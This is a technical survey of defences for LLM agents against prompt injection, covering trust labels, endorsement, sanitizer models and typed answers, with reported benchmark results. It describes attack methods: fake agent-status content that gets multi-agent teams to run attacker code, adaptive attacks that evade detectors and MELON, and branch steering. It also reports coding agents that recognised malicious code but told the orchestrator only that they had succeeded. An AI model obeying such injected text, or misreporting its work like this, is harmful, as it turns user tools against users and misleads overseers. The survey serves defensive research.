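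Zhou and colleagues' system makes the agent write programs in Haskell, whose type checker can reject forbidden actions before a program runs. An early version, called TypeGuard, completed 15 of the 21 Slack tasks without policies and 8 with them, using GPT-5.4, while CaMeL's total fell from 15 to 7. The current version of the paper calls the system ELBA and covers four models. The table shows how many of the 21 Slack tasks were completed when there was no attack.

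| Model | ELBA, no policies | ELBA, with policies | CaMeL, no policies | CaMeL, with policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 18 | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| Opus 4.8 | 16 | 9 | 16 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 16 | 10 | 17 | 5 |
| Sonnet 5 | 14 | 8 | 13 | 4 |

Both systems lose many tasks under enforcement, but CaMeL loses more. With only 21 tasks, the gap could be due to chance for some models, but it is clear for all four models in the larger set of runs under attack.

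ELBA's advantage probably comes from letting the agent read some data and then write more code. The agent can start a sub-agent with its own label, which can fall without affecting the parent. Unlike Willison's quarantined model, the sub-agent can use tools, because each tool checks the caller's current label. For example, it could fetch a page from an address in an untrusted message and return a summary that the parent passes on unread. But ELBA takes about three times as long to run as CaMeL.

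### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

Costa and colleagues sort tasks by whether the agent has to see the data before it can know what to do. Let ⟦t⟧(d) be the set of action sequences that solve task t when the stored data is d. The task is data independent if

⋂ ⟦t⟧(d) ≠ ∅, taken over every possible d,

which means that one sequence of tool calls and one final reply would work whatever the data turned out to be. Forwarding three emails is data independent, because the planner can pass them along in a variable. Summarising them also qualifies if a quarantined model does the reading. Booking a hotel only if its reviews give it more than 4 is data dependent, because some reviews call for a booking and others don't.

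Costa and colleagues classified AgentDojo's tasks by hand. The table gives the percentages for each setting.

| Type of task | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data independent, variables are enough | 47.5 | 0.0 | 18.7 | 19.0 |
| Data independent, with a quarantined model | 47.5 | 90.0 | 37.5 | 38.1 |
| Data dependent | 5.0 | 10.0 | 43.8 | 42.9 |

The basic planner can fail any task that requires it to act after reading data, even if the data doesn't affect the action. Variables and a quarantined model make these data-independent tasks possible again. An agent that completed all of them and no others would score about 56% in banking and 57% in Slack. FIDES with o1 and enforcement scored 56.2% and 54.3%, so a better planner could hardly have improved its score in either.

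Many of the data-dependent banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, such as paying a bill or updating the user's address. Garby and colleagues identify three such tasks that an agent can't complete unless somebody endorses data from the file. Some Slack tasks have the same problem. Zhou and colleagues mention one that asks the agent to forward the contents of an untrusted channel to a user named in that channel. They argue that no secure policy would allow this, because an attacker who writes in the channel could choose the recipient.

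In these tasks, the user wants text in a file to decide what the agent does, which is also what an attacker wants from a prompt injection. When Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL without policy checks on a task that said to follow a file's instructions precisely, the planner sometimes wrote a program that accepted commands from the file, with one command for each tool. The program was complete before CaMeL read the file, as the design requires, but it let anyone who could edit the file use every tool.

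Biba's transfer-path theorem implies that rearranging planners and variables cannot make such tasks possible, because an untrusted file has to determine a trusted choice of payment. The agent needs an endorsement to finish the task, which might be the user's approval of the payment or a rule that accepts short answers, such as yes or no, from a quarantined model.

Agents also lose tasks by reading untrusted data they don't need. In one Slack task, the planner, GPT-4o, asked for a list of channels although the user had already named the right one. The list was untrusted, so reading it lowered the planner's label. Costa and colleagues suggest telling planners about the labels and policies so that they can avoid such calls.

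A data-dependent task can also succeed because of how the designers assigned the labels. In one banking task, the agent must change the user's password if it finds a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transaction's untrusted description but left its amount visible as trusted data. The planner treated the amount as suspiciously high and changed the password without violating the policy. But whoever makes a payment chooses its amount. If outsiders can add transactions to the list, the label on the amount is an endorsement point, and an attacker can use the amount to influence whether the agent changes the password.

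### Tracking which inputs the model used

A label can also mark data as less trustworthy than it is. For example, the planner may have an untrusted newsletter in its conversation but answer a question using only the user's own notes. The usual rule marks the answer as untrusted, even though the newsletter did not affect it. Removing the newsletter's label from the answer would be a correction rather than an endorsement, but it is hard to know that the newsletter had no influence.

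In *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024) proposed a method that looks for a smaller set of messages that would produce a similar response. The model then generates the response again from only those messages, and the new response gets only their labels. According to Costa and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Siddiqui's, the new response is about as useful as the original and can have a less restrictive label.

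Generating the response again is a sensible precaution, because text that the model never saw on the second run can't get into the answer. The separation isn't perfect, since an omitted message may still have affected which messages were kept. Costa and colleagues left this kind of tracking out of FIDES for simplicity. *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) builds it into an agent, using the model's attention or a second model's judgement to decide which labels to pass on.

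*Sightline* (Xu, Li et al., 2026) gives the most detailed error rates so far. It studies places where open-source programs insert data, such as a document or a user's question, into a language model's prompt. Between 12% and 14% of these inputs had no visible effect on the model's output, so a perfect tracker could remove the label from only about one input in eight. The gain could be larger for agents, because their long conversations may contain more irrelevant material than a short prompt does.

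The tool, Sightline, runs the model once over the finished prompt and output and measures the attention from the output to each input. Attention is the mechanism by which the model carries information from one part of a text to another. Because models attend to many things they don't use, a classifier trained on labelled examples turns these measurements into a score for each input. If the score falls below a threshold, Sightline removes that input's label.

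Xu and colleagues choose the threshold to limit how often the tool misses an input that did matter. They take one such input from each of n calibration projects and rank the scores. For a target miss rate α, the threshold is the k-th lowest score, where

k = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋.

If a new project is like the others, the score of an input that matters there is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so the chance that it falls below the threshold is at most k/(n + 1), which is no more than α. With 1,000 projects and a target of 1%, the threshold is the tenth-lowest score.

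At that target, Sightline missed about 1% of the inputs that mattered on each of the four models tested. It removed the labels from between 43.9% and 65.6% of the inputs that didn't matter, depending on the model, compared with 22.4% to 37.7% for the best rival on each model. Checking a call took 0.12 to 0.20 seconds. Inside an agent, Sightline removed about half of the unnecessary labels, and no attack got a forbidden call past the integrity policy.

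These rates depend on three language models' judgments of which inputs had really mattered, and on plausible prompt values that another model made up because real ones were not available. In a separate check, Xu and colleagues planted unique names and numbers in prompts and looked for them in the outputs. Sightline caught all 476 cases in which the model had copied the planted value.

The 1% also applies to an average case, and an attacker will look for an unusual one. Xu and colleagues prove that an input can receive almost no attention yet still flip the output if its content changes, so a faint signal never proves that an input is harmless. Methods that test an input by removing it can also fail when the same content appears twice in a prompt. Removing either copy changes nothing, so the method may conclude that neither mattered. An attacker could exploit this by sending the same email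 twice. When Xu and colleagues duplicated content, Sightline still performed well, while the simplest removal method fell close to chance.

Short, confident answers are especially hard to track, and an agent's decisions often take that form. When Xu and colleagues set Sightline to miss 5% of the inputs that affected one model's outputs, it missed 10.1% of them for the fifth of outputs in which the model was most confident. Setting a separate threshold for each level of confidence could lower this rate, but Sightline would then remove slightly fewer labels.

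Each time the tracker misses an untrusted input's influence, it labels that influence as trusted, which is an accidental endorsement. Suppose an agent makes 50 decisions that each depend on an untrusted input, and the tracker misses each one independently with probability 1%. The chance of at least one miss is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. Most misses would do no harm, because most untrusted emails are not attacks, but an attacker who can keep sending emails can try many times.

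*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests showing the uncertainty by replacing yes-or-no labels with estimates of how much an output reveals about each input. A policy could then allow a little influence on a calendar entry and almost none on a payment, though someone would have to set those limits.

Better tracking would help the agent that asked for a list of channels it didn't need, but not the one that has to pay the bill described in a file. That payment depends on the file, so even a perfect tracker would keep the untrusted label, and the policy would still block the payment.

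## Agents that summarise or extract as upgraders

To get the bill paid, a designer might have one model read the file and report its contents to a second model, which makes the payment. The second model never sees the file, so a hidden instruction can reach it only through the report. Whether the report gets a higher trust label than the file depends on how the surrounding software treats the report, and three designs that would look similar on a diagram treat it differently.

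### What happens to the summary's label

Suppose a user asks an agent to read a supplier's emails and act on them, and a quarantined model summarises the emails in a paragraph.

The summary can keep the emails' untrusted label, as it does in FIDES. This involves no endorsement, because no label is raised. An email can still make the summary empty, but that only leaves the message blank. Costa and colleagues note that a stricter policy could prevent this by requiring the message text to be trusted, but it would also block every genuine summary of outside email.

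Alternatively, the program can relabel the summary as trusted, on the grounds that a model has reduced the emails to their substance. This endorsement makes the summariser a trusted upgrader, but the decision is at least visible. In the LLMbda language, it requires an explicit endorse operation, which a reviewer can find, question and delete.

In the last design, the summary goes straight into the conversation of a second agent that can use tools. The software keeps no labels, or doesn't attach them to messages between agents, so the summary appears simply as a message from another agent. The second agent then chooses its tools with outside text in its context, and treats that text as more reliable than the emails it came from. This handoff is also an endorsement point, although no code raises a label.

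| Treatment of the summary | Does trust go up? | Who decided that it should? |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps the emails' untrusted label | No | Nobody has to |
| The program relabels it as trusted | Yes | Whoever wrote or approved the endorsement |
| It enters another agent's conversation as a colleague's report | Yes | Nobody |

The unlabelled report is the most dangerous of these because there is no explicit endorsement that a designer could later remove or restrict to one purpose. Every new sub-agent that reads outside data also adds another implicit endorsement point.

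This design is also only a partial safeguard. Suppose a coding agent fetches web pages through a second model, which reads each page in a separate conversation and returns only a summary. This keeps the raw page, and some attacks, out of the main conversation. But if the summary comes back as an ordinary tool result and the main agent can still run commands, an attacker can succeed with a page whose summary leads the agent to run a harmful command.

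*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) calls this kind of failure authority laundering, in which a value that should only be evidence is used to choose or trigger a privileged action. For example, a log from a failed software build may show which file broke, but it should not determine whether the agent runs commands on a live database.

### How a system loses a label it meant to keep

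A system can slip from the labelled design into the unlabelled one by accident. Garby and colleagues found that in CaMeL, an untrusted value becomes trusted once a program inserts it into text. This gap is serious for summaries, because programs often put them into a template, between a greeting and a signature. The finished message then counts as trusted, and a policy that checks it just before sending lets it through.

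Garby and colleagues point out that CaMeL's retry loop, which starts each new attempt with clean labels, does more damage the more often it runs. Whether a policy blocked one attempt reveals a single bit, a leak that most information-flow tracking systems tolerate. But the loop runs outside CaMeL's label tracking, so an attacker who can keep it going could extract a whole secret one bit at a time. The loop also lets untrusted data influence one program after another through the failures that data causes.

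Garby and colleagues' agent, Randori, avoids this by writing and repairing its program against an artificial version of the world, where tool results can't contain an attack, and only then running the finished program on real data. But information-flow errors don't show up in the artificial world, so the agent gets no warning that a policy will block its program.

### Sub-agents that pass on hostile content

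Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, tested what happens when agents trust one another's reports. They used three open-source frameworks for building teams of agents: AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT. In many such teams, an orchestrator assigns the work, one sub-agent reads files or web pages, and another runs code. The user asked the team to look at a file or page written by an attacker. Its content imitated the status information that agents use to coordinate, which the orchestrator relies on to decide which agent to call next.

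With a malicious web page, the attacker's code ran in 45% to 64% of trials, depending on the framework and how it organised its agents. Three known prompt-injection templates almost never worked on these systems. When a user directly asked agent teams using GPT-4o to run malicious code, they refused 72% of the time and never ran it. But with the malicious web page, teams using the same model ran the attacker's code in 58% to 90% of trials.

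Triedman and colleagues describe the sub-agents as confused deputies, meaning programs that an outsider tricks into misusing their authority. The sub-agent includes the attacker's request in its own report, and the orchestrator accepts the report because it comes from a sub-agent. In several Crew AI trials, the coding agent recognised the attacker's code as malicious and wrote warnings into it, but told the orchestrator only that it had succeeded. The orchestrator received no label marking the code as dangerous, and ordered the coding agent to run it.

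One agent's refusal didn't always stop malicious code from running. In one AutoGen trial, the coding agent declined to produce the code, so the agent that reads files wrote some. It added a comment warning against running the code, but a third agent ran it.

These models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably resist more of the attacks. The results also varied widely between set-ups. An attack from a local file succeeded in 77% of trials with one arrangement of AutoGen but only 3% with MetaGPT. Triedman and colleagues did not measure how much of an attack survives when a sub-agent condenses a long page, so their figures are better evidence about trusting reports than about summarising. But the underlying weakness doesn't depend on the age of the model. The frameworks did not properly separate trusted from untrusted content, so a web page could get code run unless an agent became suspicious.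 If the report had carried an untrusted label, a policy could have refused to run code based on it, whether or not any agent noticed the attack.

### A free-text summary against the four tests

Making the endorsement explicit would fix the missing label but would not make the endorsement sound. A summariser does badly on most of the four tests for an endorsement point.

A designer has to specify the acceptable outputs in advance, but can't write down the correct summaries of emails that haven't arrived yet. Code can limit a summary's length or reject web addresses, but a short paragraph without links can still contain a false claim that the supplier has a new bank account. Requiring "a faithful summary" doesn't help, because checking faithfulness means comparing what the summary says with what the emails say, and ordinary code can't interpret either.

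The check also has to be one that the attacker's data can't steer, whereas a summariser judges the emails by reading them. The attacker doesn't even need to plant an instruction. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, define a property called judgment integrity to cover such cases. Let J(q, d) be the agent's decision on a user's request q after reading data d. Let δ be a planted addition that doesn't change the right answer, and write d ⊕ δ for the data with the addition. Judgment integrity requires that, for every such δ,

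J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d).

In one example from Qu and colleagues, a research paper includes the claim that leading experts regard it as the best work in its field. The claim isn't an instruction and has no bearing on the paper's merits, but it could lead an agent to review the paper more favourably. Qu and colleagues judge that CaMeL and similar systems do not enforce this property, because they control tool calls and not the model's assessment of what it reads.

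The equation is a good definition, but a designer could not turn it into a check. It covers every possible addition, and the designer would have to know the right answer to tell whether an addition changes it. Adding a second model to compare the summary with the emails doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker can steer that model through the emails too. If the second model reads only the summary, it can't tell what the summariser left out.

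An explicit endorsement can at least pass the test that requires upgrades to be marked and logged, but an unlabelled report fails even that test because nothing marks its arrival as an upgrade.

The hardest problem to fix is that an upgrader must check the property the later action relies on. At best, a summariser produces text that is fluent, relevant and accurate about its source, but a payment relies on the source being honest. If a thief's email claims that a supplier has changed banks, an accurate summary will repeat the claim, and a better summariser will repeat it more reliably.

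The empty summary causes the opposite problem, because it contains nothing for a filter to block. If the user told the agent to pay the bill unless the emails mention a dispute, an attacker who can blank the summary can get the bill paid.

### Models that clean tool results

When a model summarises outside text, the rewriting removes many injections. The best evidence comes from models used only to clean what an agent reads.

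Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, placed a model called the Sanitizer between an agent and its tools. The Sanitizer receives the user's request and each tool result, rewrites the result to leave out anything that looks malicious, and passes only the new version to the agent. The system has no labels, but the Sanitizer acts as an upgrader because the agent relies on it to make the text safe.

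On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, the Sanitizer cut the attack success rate from 57.7% to zero. With no attack, the agent completed 74.1% of user tasks, down from 83.0% without the Sanitizer but well above CaMeL's published 53.6%. Bhagwatkar and colleagues investigated nine tasks on which performance had dropped and found only two in which the Sanitizer had removed something the agent needed. *CommandSans* (2025), which also removes injected instructions from tool results, had a smaller effect on a benchmark where few attacks worked to begin with. It lowered the attack success rate from 8.6% to 4.3% for basic attacks and from 3.5% to 1.1% for enhanced ones.

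Bhagwatkar and colleagues concluded from their zero result that the benchmarks' attacks were too weak. They built a harder test on AgentDojo's Slack tasks that tried a stronger attack whenever a weaker one failed. They also tested PromptArmor, which asks a model to find the injected text and then deletes it. The table shows the additional percentage of attacks that succeeded at each stage.

| Stage | Sanitizer | PromptArmor |
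|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo's existing attack | 0.0 | 8.0 |
| Fixed templates that disguise the attack as harmless information | 12.5 | 64.0 |
| A model that revises the attack, using feedback and knowledge of the defence | 17.5 | 3.5 |
| Total | 30.0 | 75.5 |

Bhagwatkar and colleagues think the Sanitizer did better because it rewrites the whole result, whereas PromptArmor has to recognise an attack before deleting it. They call the Sanitizer's failures limited, which is fair for a filter facing a determined attacker. But the result is poor for an endorsement, because if a policy had treated the rewritten text as trusted, the 30% of these attacks that got past the Sanitizer would also have gained a trusted label.

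The Sanitizer's confidence doesn't help detect attacks, either. Bhagwatkar and colleagues measured how uncertain the model was about each word it wrote, and the average was almost the same whether or not the tool result contained an attack. A designer therefore couldn't rely on catching attacks by sending the uncertain cases to a person.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave its attacker less information. The attacker didn't know which defence was in place and learned only whether an attack had worked. A language model had six rounds to improve the planted text. DataFilter, another model that cleans tool results, let through 12.6% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks on an agent using GPT-4o-mini, but 33.4% of the improved ones. With the same budget, the best of four earlier automated attacks succeeded only 5.7% of the time against DataFilter. Those earlier attacks also adapt to their target,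 but a developer who had tested with them would have greatly overrated DataFilter.

Ma and colleagues also sorted user tasks by how much each lets outside content determine the agent's action. Attacks worked best when the user left the action to the content, as in a request to do everything on a to-do list at a given web address. For these tasks, the improved attacks got past DataFilter and two detection filters 46% to 54% of the time. The user has asked the agent to carry out the entries on the list, so an extra entry doesn't have to look like an attack, and a cleaner can't determine who wrote each one. An agent with strict labels can't complete these tasks without an endorsement, so designers have the most reason to want model-based cleaning for the tasks where it is weakest.

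These figures come from a small, older model, and the choice of model matters a great deal. With Claude Haiku 4.5, AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time with no defence. A low attack rate may therefore reflect the agent's own resistance more than the cleaner's effectiveness. Systems that track where data came from, such as CaMeL, don't depend on recognising an attack, so rewording an attack doesn't get it past them if their policies are right. But CaMeL completed the fewest ordinary tasks of the ten defences on four of the five models.

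Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, put far more effort into their attacks, including a competition with over 500 participants. They broke 12 published defences, most with success rates above 90%. None of the 12 cleans or summarises text, so the results apply to cleaners only indirectly. Four are detectors, which classify text as safe or unsafe, a simpler version of the judgement a cleaner has to make. The attacks beat three of them more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time.

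Attacks on MELON, another of the defences, show that a harmless summary is weak evidence that its source is harmless. MELON runs the agent a second time, asking it to summarise the tool results instead of carrying out the user's request. If the agent makes any of the same tool calls in both runs, MELON concludes that the results contain an attack. Attackers who knew how MELON worked beat it 95% of the time, using text that took effect only during the real task.

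Ordinary code could do the cleaning instead. An attacker can't persuade it to let something through, but it removes text without understanding it. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) examines attacks that imitate the characters separating one piece of data from the next. Models accept many characters as separators, so the code has to strip a wide range of them, which damages the web addresses and file paths that ordinary tasks need. Stripping made the attacks less successful, but it also made the agents much less useful.

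### What removing crude attacks is worth

Cleaning is worth having when attacks are numerous and unsophisticated. Bhagwatkar and colleagues report that the Sanitizer missed 0.47% of attacks in their benchmark tests. Nasr and colleagues similarly consider detectors useful against opportunistic attackers, as one part of a larger defence. But an attacker who tests different wordings against the cleaner will succeed much more often than 0.47% of the time, as the 30% in the staged test indicates.

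Cleaning may also reduce harm that labels permit, such as an agent recommending a bad hotel because of planted praise. Costa and colleagues' example policies treat the agent's reply to its user as inconsequential, so they don't check a distorted summary even if the user acts on it. A cleaner might remove what caused the distortion.

None of these benefits requires a higher label. The software can clean the emails, summarise them and still mark the summary as untrusted. Any attack the cleaner misses is then subject to the same policy as it would be without the cleaner. If a designer instead removes the untrusted label because of the cleaner's success rate, the system treats the attacker's text as trusted whenever the cleaner misses an attack.

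### Extracting a value and then checking it

A designer can ask the quarantined model for one value, such as an account number or a file name, instead of a summary. The request is narrower, but whoever wrote the source can still choose the value the model finds.

Garby and colleagues measured the benefits and drawbacks of endorsing such data without checking whether it is true. Randori's program may endorse data from a file if the model writes the endorsement into the program before anything from outside can influence it. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, removing this permission cut successful runs from 36 to 30 out of 48 with one model and from 31 to 26 with another. The margins of error are wide, but some loss is to be expected because three of the 16 tasks are impossible without an endorsement.

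With endorsement allowed, only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded, both against GPT-5.2 and with the same combination of task and attack. The user had asked the agent to make a payment as a file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Garby and colleagues ran each combination three times per model, so this attack worked two times out of three. The overall rate is much lower because it includes many combinations in which the agent's program never contained the tool call that the attack needed. Removing the endorsement blocked the attack, but it also prevented the agent from paying genuine bills in this way.

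Santos-Grueiro puts a check between extraction and endorsement. Suppose a model reads a build log and proposes the path of the file that failed. The path stays untrusted until ordinary code converts it to a standard form and checks it against trusted records. The code then issues a typed release, which is permission to use this value in one particular field. An editing tool can now use the path to open the file, but the path can't be used to select the tool or mark a change as approved.

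The agent may still quote the rest of the log in a comment, but the quotation remains untrusted because of its origin. If another agent reads the comment before acting, the text is still untrusted. The same rule applies to summaries and saved memories, so passing through another agent doesn't make them more trustworthy.

As with the PDF converter in Qubes, separate code limits what a compromised reader can pass on. Even if the model misreads the log completely, the worst it can do is propose a path that the check allows.

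In 400 trials on code repositories, the system safely completed 231 tasks, and Santos-Grueiro observed no unauthorised value, effect or tool call getting past the checks. Santos-Grueiro leaves it to whoever writes the checks to make them strict enough. A valid path can still lead to a file that the attacker wants the agent to change. An attacker who could once have written a whole paragraph can now only choose among the permitted files, so the remaining harm depends on which files are permitted.

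## Short typed answers and how much they let through

With the build log, an attacker can still choose any file that the check permits. A designer can leave the attacker far fewer choices by asking the quarantined model for a typed output, an answer in a fixed form such as yes or no, a number, or an option from a list. The question "Does this email ask for a meeting?" has two possible answers, and neither can contain an instruction. If a designer endorses any model's output, an answer like this is the strongest candidate.

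### Forcing an answer into a type

Telling a model to answer yes or no isn't enough, because a planted instruction may lead it to write something else. Constrained decoding rules that out. A language model gives every possible next token t a probability p(t), and the software running the model picks one. Under constrained decoding, the software first works out the set A of tokens that could still lead to a valid answer. It then picks only from A, using the probabilities

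p′(t) = p(t) / Σ p(u), where the sum covers every token u in A.

Suppose a malicious email makes the model assign 97% probability to the opening of the attacker's message, 2% to "yes" and 1% to "no". The software ignores the 97% and returns "yes" two times out of three. This blocks the attacker's message, but the program receives a "yes" that looks the same as one the model gave a high probability. An extra "unclear" option would help when the model is unsure for reasons other than an attack, but an attacker can aim for that answer too.

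*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) describes three agents built on this principle. Only four types may pass from the quarantined model to the model that acts: whole numbers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values, and choices from a list the designer has vetted. The shopping agent's quarantined model reads each customer review and returns two scores from 0 to 10, for how strongly the review supports the product and how relevant it is. The calendar agent receives a list of time slots instead of the other person's emails. The bug-fixing agent receives a bug category, an estimate of the size of the fix, and the file and line numbers of suspicious code.

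The shopping and calendar tests used GPT-4o, and the bug-fixing test used GPT-5.2.

| Agent | Tasks completed, full text | Tasks completed, typed answers | Attacks that succeeded, full text | Attacks that succeeded, typed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

Typed answers didn't hurt the agent's performance in the first two cases, where a few numbers or time slots hold most of what it needs. In the third, the agent fixed 81 of 180 bugs, down from about 123. Jacob and colleagues attribute the drop to losing the explanations in real bug reports, which a category and some line numbers can't replace.

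The zeros in the last column are expected from the design, since every attack in the tests was an instruction in free text. The study did not cover attacks that mislead the agent with false information. A false bug report could still point the agent to a correct password check and describe it as faulty logic, using only valid categories and line numbers. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could mislead the quarantined model into returning irrelevant information, so their claim that the design guarantees a safe patch is too strong.

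The shopping agent has a second protection that doesn't come from types. It uses the median of the review scores, so with eight honest reviews and one hostile one, the result stays between the two middle honest scores whatever score the hostile review gets. An attacker would have to write more than half the reviews to control the median completely.

Some of the permitted types are also less restrictive than they sound. A score from 0 to 10 has only 11 possible values, but a type that allows any whole number also allows a ten-digit bank account number, which may be all a thief needs.

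### FIDES's capacity labels

Costa and colleagues include the type in the label itself. They order types by how much information each can carry:

bool ⊑ enum["a", "b", "c"] ⊑ string.

The type bool is a yes or no, enum is a choice from a list, and string is free text of any length. A label is a pair (ℓ, μ), where ℓ is the usual security label and μ is the type. A yes-or-no answer about a stranger's email is untrusted with type bool, while a summary of the email is untrusted with type string. A policy can let the answer influence a consequential action but bar the summary from doing so. The answer stays labeled untrusted, so the endorsement happens in the policy that accepts it.

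Suppose a user asks the agent to read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. FIDES keeps the emails in a variable and has the quarantined model answer yes or no. The planner reads only that answer. If it is yes, the planner has the quarantined model extract the date, time and guests into a second variable, then passes that variable to the calendar tool without reading it.

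Costa and colleagues reason that the untrusted emails have only one bit of influence here, but this counts only their influence on the planner. The email also supplies the date, time and guest list, so a stranger who requests a meeting can determine nearly everything about the event. This may be acceptable for a calendar. If a payment tool worked the same way, the stranger would supply the account number through the second variable, and one bit would greatly understate the stranger's influence.

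They also suggest letting the quarantined model choose the agent's next task from a list: schedule a meeting, send an out-of-office reply, or forward the email. A choice among three options carries less than two bits of information, but the forwarding option sends the user's mail to someone else.

FIDES's published scores don't measure any of this, because Costa and colleagues left constrained decoding out of their tests. They found it unnecessary for most AgentDojo tasks. Garby and colleagues object that such exceptions are hard to audit, since a reviewer of a particular run can't tell whether a value that got through was a harmless exception or a real leak.

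### The endorse construct and its theorem

In the LLMbda language, a programmer must write each exception as an endorse operation, which takes a new label and a value. Garby and colleagues give the example of an agent that replies to emails and puts a category in the subject line. The mail tool accepts only trusted subjects. A quarantined model reads the email and returns a category such as "general", the program endorses the category, and the tool sends the reply.

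Each label has an integrity part and a secrecy part. If the new label has integrity part i and the value's own label has secrecy part s, the result gets the label

pc ⊔ ⟨i, s⟩,

where pc covers whatever influenced the program's decision to run this step. The value therefore takes on the new integrity but keeps its old secrecy, so a secret password is still secret after endorsement.

Garby and colleagues prove, with a computer-checked proof, that secrecy survives endorsement. Whatever an attacker puts in the untrusted data, and however the program uses endorse, secret data can't affect public outputs except by affecting whether the program finishes. The theorem has to deal in probabilities because language models give varying answers. Take two runs that differ only in their secrets and fail to finish with probabilities d₁ and d₂. The statistical distance Δ between their public outputs, which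 is half the sum of the differences in probability, then satisfies

Δ ≤ (d₁ + d₂) / 2.

If both runs always finish, each public output is exactly as likely in one as in the other.

The theorem doesn't protect the integrity of anything the program endorses, because endorse exists to weaken integrity. If an agent endorses an account number from a file, the theorem guarantees that the operation won't leak the user's balance, but not that the money will reach the right person. The theorem guarantees nothing in a system whose labels don't cover secrecy.

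Garby and colleagues sketch a version of endorse that limits the damage to integrity by working only for values on a fixed list. The program endorses a copy of the value and compares the copy with the list. If the copy matches, the program returns it as trusted. Otherwise it returns the original, which is still untrusted. The program has to endorse before checking because a check on the untrusted original would make pc untrusted, and the endorsement would then have no effect. The programmer also has to fix the list in advance, because a list that changes during the run would not limit what the program may endorse.

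### Counting the attacker's choices

Garby and colleagues have not yet proved a formal limit on how much influence the fixed-list version lets through, but the informal calculation is short. If the list has n options, an attacker who fully controls the answer can produce n different results, which is log₂ n bits of influence. With k such answers there are nᵏ possible combinations, so the limit is

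log₂(nᵏ) = k · log₂ n.

Suppose an agent sorts 20 emails into eight categories. Each answer carries at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits, so all 20 together carry at most 60 bits, enough for about 1.15 × 10¹⁸ combinations of answers. If the program also reacts when the model fails to return a category, failure counts as a ninth option and the limit rises to about 63 bits.

Few attackers would control all 60 bits. Somebody who sent one of the 20 emails controls at most 3 bits, provided the quarantined model reads each email in a separate conversation. If it reads all 20 together, one email might influence every category, and the sender's limit is 60 bits again. LLMbda has a fork operation to keep the emails separate, which runs a prompt in a temporary copy of the conversation and then discards the copy.

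The number of answers needs a limit as well. A program that keeps asking questions until the answer is "done" lets the attacker decide how many answers there are. FIDES's capacity labels don't prevent this, because joining a label with itself gives the same label. A thousand yes-or-no answers combined are still labeled bool, although together they can carry a thousand bits.

One endorsed answer could also lead the program to generate code containing more endorsements. Garby and colleagues propose blocking this by banning the raw endorse operation from generated code and permanently marking every endorsed value. Their wrapper does not endorse values that are already marked.

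Bits are a good measure of how much text an attacker could get through a typed answer. At 8 bits per character, 60 bits would hold seven characters, too few for most useful instructions, and the planner would first have to decode them from a list of categories. Jacob and colleagues cap the length of lists to prevent such attacks.

### When one bit decides a payment

A bit count is a poor measure of how much harm an answer can do. The agent that sorts 20 emails gives an attacker up to 60 bits, and the worst result may be some misfiled mail. Another agent uses the quarantined model to check whether an invoice is ready to pay and sends $40,000 if the answer is yes, so an attacker needs only one bit to control whether the money is sent.

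Let V be the set of allowed answers and h(v) the harm if the attacker obtains answer v. The most that an attacker can do with one answer is

max h(v), taken over every v in V.

How much short typed answers let through depends on what the program does with each one. Cutting the list of allowed answers from eight to two makes no difference if the harmful answer is one of the two.

People who rank software bugs have run into the same problem. Lacombe and Bardin (2025), in *Attacker Control and Bug Prioritization*, discuss an older measure, the logarithm of the number of values an attacker can give a variable. In their example, a short program has two bugs that each make it copy too much data into a 256-byte space. With the first bug, the attacker can choose any of 40 enormous sizes, all close to 2⁶⁴ bytes, and the program always crashes. With the second, the attacker can choose any size from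 257 to 296 bytes, also 40 values. These smaller copies can overwrite the address that tells the program where to continue, so the attacker can take control of the program. Both bugs score log₂ 40, or about 5.3 bits, but the second is far more dangerous.

Lacombe and Bardin propose giving each possible value v a threat weight w(v) and adding up the weights. The sum is reasonable for deciding which bug to fix first, but the largest weight is a better guide for an endorsement, since an attacker who controls the answer will choose the worst value.

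Askarov and Myers measure influence differently, using what they call attacker impact. An attack's impact is the set of all attacks that would lead to the same trusted events, such as changes to trusted variables. If a program ignores an email, every possible email leads to the same events, so the set contains every attack. If the email decides between yes and no, the attacks divide into two smaller sets, and a smaller set means the attacker has more power. Attacker impact reflects how finely an attacker can steer the program, but it gives a calendar entry and a large payment equal weight.

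### Steering an agent between approved actions

An attacker who controls one bit can use it to select a harmful step already in the agent's plan. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this branch steering. It studies agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner can't predict what a web page will show, so it writes a plan with many branches, and a fake button can send the agent down a dangerous one. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the same weakness in a team of agents, where untrusted data can determine which of two prepared requests a sub-agent receives but can't introduce a third.

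*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 101 tasks, including bank transfers and changes to medical doses. Attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time against an ordinary agent and 89.5% of the time against one that separated a planner from a quarantined model. Separation alone did very little because the attacks used actions that the plan already allowed.

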